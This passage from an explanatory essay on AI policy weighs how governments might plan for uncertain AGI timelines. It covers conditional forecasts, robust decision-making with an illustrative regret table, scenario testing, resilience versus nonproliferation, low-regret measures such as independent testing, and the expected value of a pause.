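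Finally, they recommend conditional forecasts. A 20% chance of AGI by some date doesn't tell an official whether a treaty or a subsidy would change that chance. Two forecasts would be more useful, one assuming that the government signs the treaty and one assuming that it doesn't. Such forecasts may be hard to make well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but whether they can make good conditional forecasts is still an open question. Conditional forecasts are also difficult to check, because only one of the two conditions will occur and the other forecast can't be compared with a result. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) adds that people have predicted AI's abilities much better than its politics, and most of the conditions an official cares about are political.

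### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

If people can't agree on probabilities, they can try to choose a plan without them. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision-making. Analysts run a proposed plan through many possible futures, often by computer, and find the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well in most of the futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

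One common way to compare the plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. The table gives the total losses for three plans in billions of dollars, including the cost of preparing, with the regret in brackets. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | AGI doesn't arrive | AGI arrives with warning | AGI arrives by surprise | Largest regret |
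|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 100 (20) | 1,000 (400) | 400 |
| Prepare moderately | 5 (5) | 80 (0) | 700 (100) | 100 |
| Prepare for the worst | 150 (150) | 190 (110) | 600 (0) | 150 |

Moderate preparation has the smallest maximum regret, so someone who wanted to avoid a bad mistake would choose it without estimating any probabilities. But huge losses can still determine the choice. If every loss in the surprise column were ten times as large, moderate preparation would have a maximum regret of $1,000 billion, and this method would favor preparing for the worst instead. A planner can still justify almost anything by adding a terrible enough future to the list, so people who disagree about probabilities may end up disagreeing about which futures to include.

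The futures should therefore differ in more than how bad they are. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, has five scenarios for testing policies, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one developer or many control it, and each has two endings. In one ending of the plateau scenario, investors lose interest and people calmly get used to helpful tools. In the other, a late breakthrough leads to a powerful model that anyone can download, hackers remove its safeguards, and attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments. A plan that skipped cyber defense because AI had seemed to stall would fail in the second ending.

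In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) applies a similar test to plans for 2027. He puts the chance that AI can take over AI research that year at somewhat under 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback in case AI can't take over the research by then. For example, a safety institute that spends its five-year budget in one year because it expects superintelligence would have no staff left if superintelligence arrived later.

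### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would prefer governments to focus on resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI to keep it out of the wrong hands. They think such limits are hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everybody. They would put more of the defenses where attacks happen. For example, an email provider can block fraudulent messages whether they come from a person or from any AI model.

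Resilience has the great advantage of being useful whether or not AI advances as forecast. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack benefits even if AI never improves again. Resilience works best against repeated harms of limited scale, because people can learn from the earlier ones. It is much less reassuring against a disaster nobody recovers from. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience rests partly on their forecast that AI's effects will spread slowly enough for people to adapt.

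Their argument about the harm from restrictions is stronger. Sarma and colleagues list several ways rules written for a threat that never arrives could do damage. Large companies can afford to comply more easily than start-ups. Limits on open models could leave a few developers with most of the power, and badly written rules could stop people from using today's AI for defense. Nobody can count the research that scientists never began because of a rule. An agency's budget shows its spending but not these losses, so officials using the decision rule will tend to set C too low.

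Preparing for AGI can also take attention from harm that AI is doing now. If an agency assigns 10 of its 20 specialists to superintelligence, only 10 are left to deal with fraud, faulty medical software and unfair hiring systems. This is a serious objection to work that is useful only if AGI arrives. It is a weaker objection to funding a testing team, because specialists who can find dangerous abilities in new models can also find ordinary faults in older ones.

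### What both sides can accept

People who expect AGI soon and people who doubt it could reasonably agree on several measures, because each is useful either way or costs very little:

- **Independent testing.** Governments need to check what developers tell them about today's models, and would need to do so urgently if a company said it had built AGI.
- **Regular monitoring.** Tracking AI's abilities, its share of AI research and its effects on jobs would give early notice of fast progress, and would also provide evidence if progress stalls.
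- **Cyber defense and biological early warning.** Criminals already attack computer systems, and natural pandemics will happen again.
- **Benefits and retraining programs that can expand quickly.** These would help in any recession. Karger and colleagues found strong support among experts for targeted measures such as retraining, and the public supports them too. The public also supports broader measures such as a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

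Sarma and colleagues recommend several of these investments, along with international forums where governments can coordinate. They call them robust because they keep their value whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology.

However, a list that everyone can accept will mostly contain cheap measures, and these may not be enough. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time if AGI arrives by 2029. Mowshowitz writes that he hasn't seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. In terms of the rule, he thinks r is close to zero for everything that could be ready by then.

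That is why he wants more time, and why Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Slowing AI down works differently from the measures on the list because its main effect is on w, the chance of having enough warning to act. Suppose that a delay raised this chance from 80% to 95%, and that governments with enough warning could prevent half of a $1,000 billion loss. The delay would be worth:

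p × 0.15 × 0.50 × $1,000 billion

The expected benefit of the delay is $15 billion for someone who puts the chance of arrival at 20%, but $0.75 billion for someone who puts it at 1%. If the delay cost $5 billion in lost benefits from AI, the two would disagree about whether it was worthwhile, even if they agreed on every other number.
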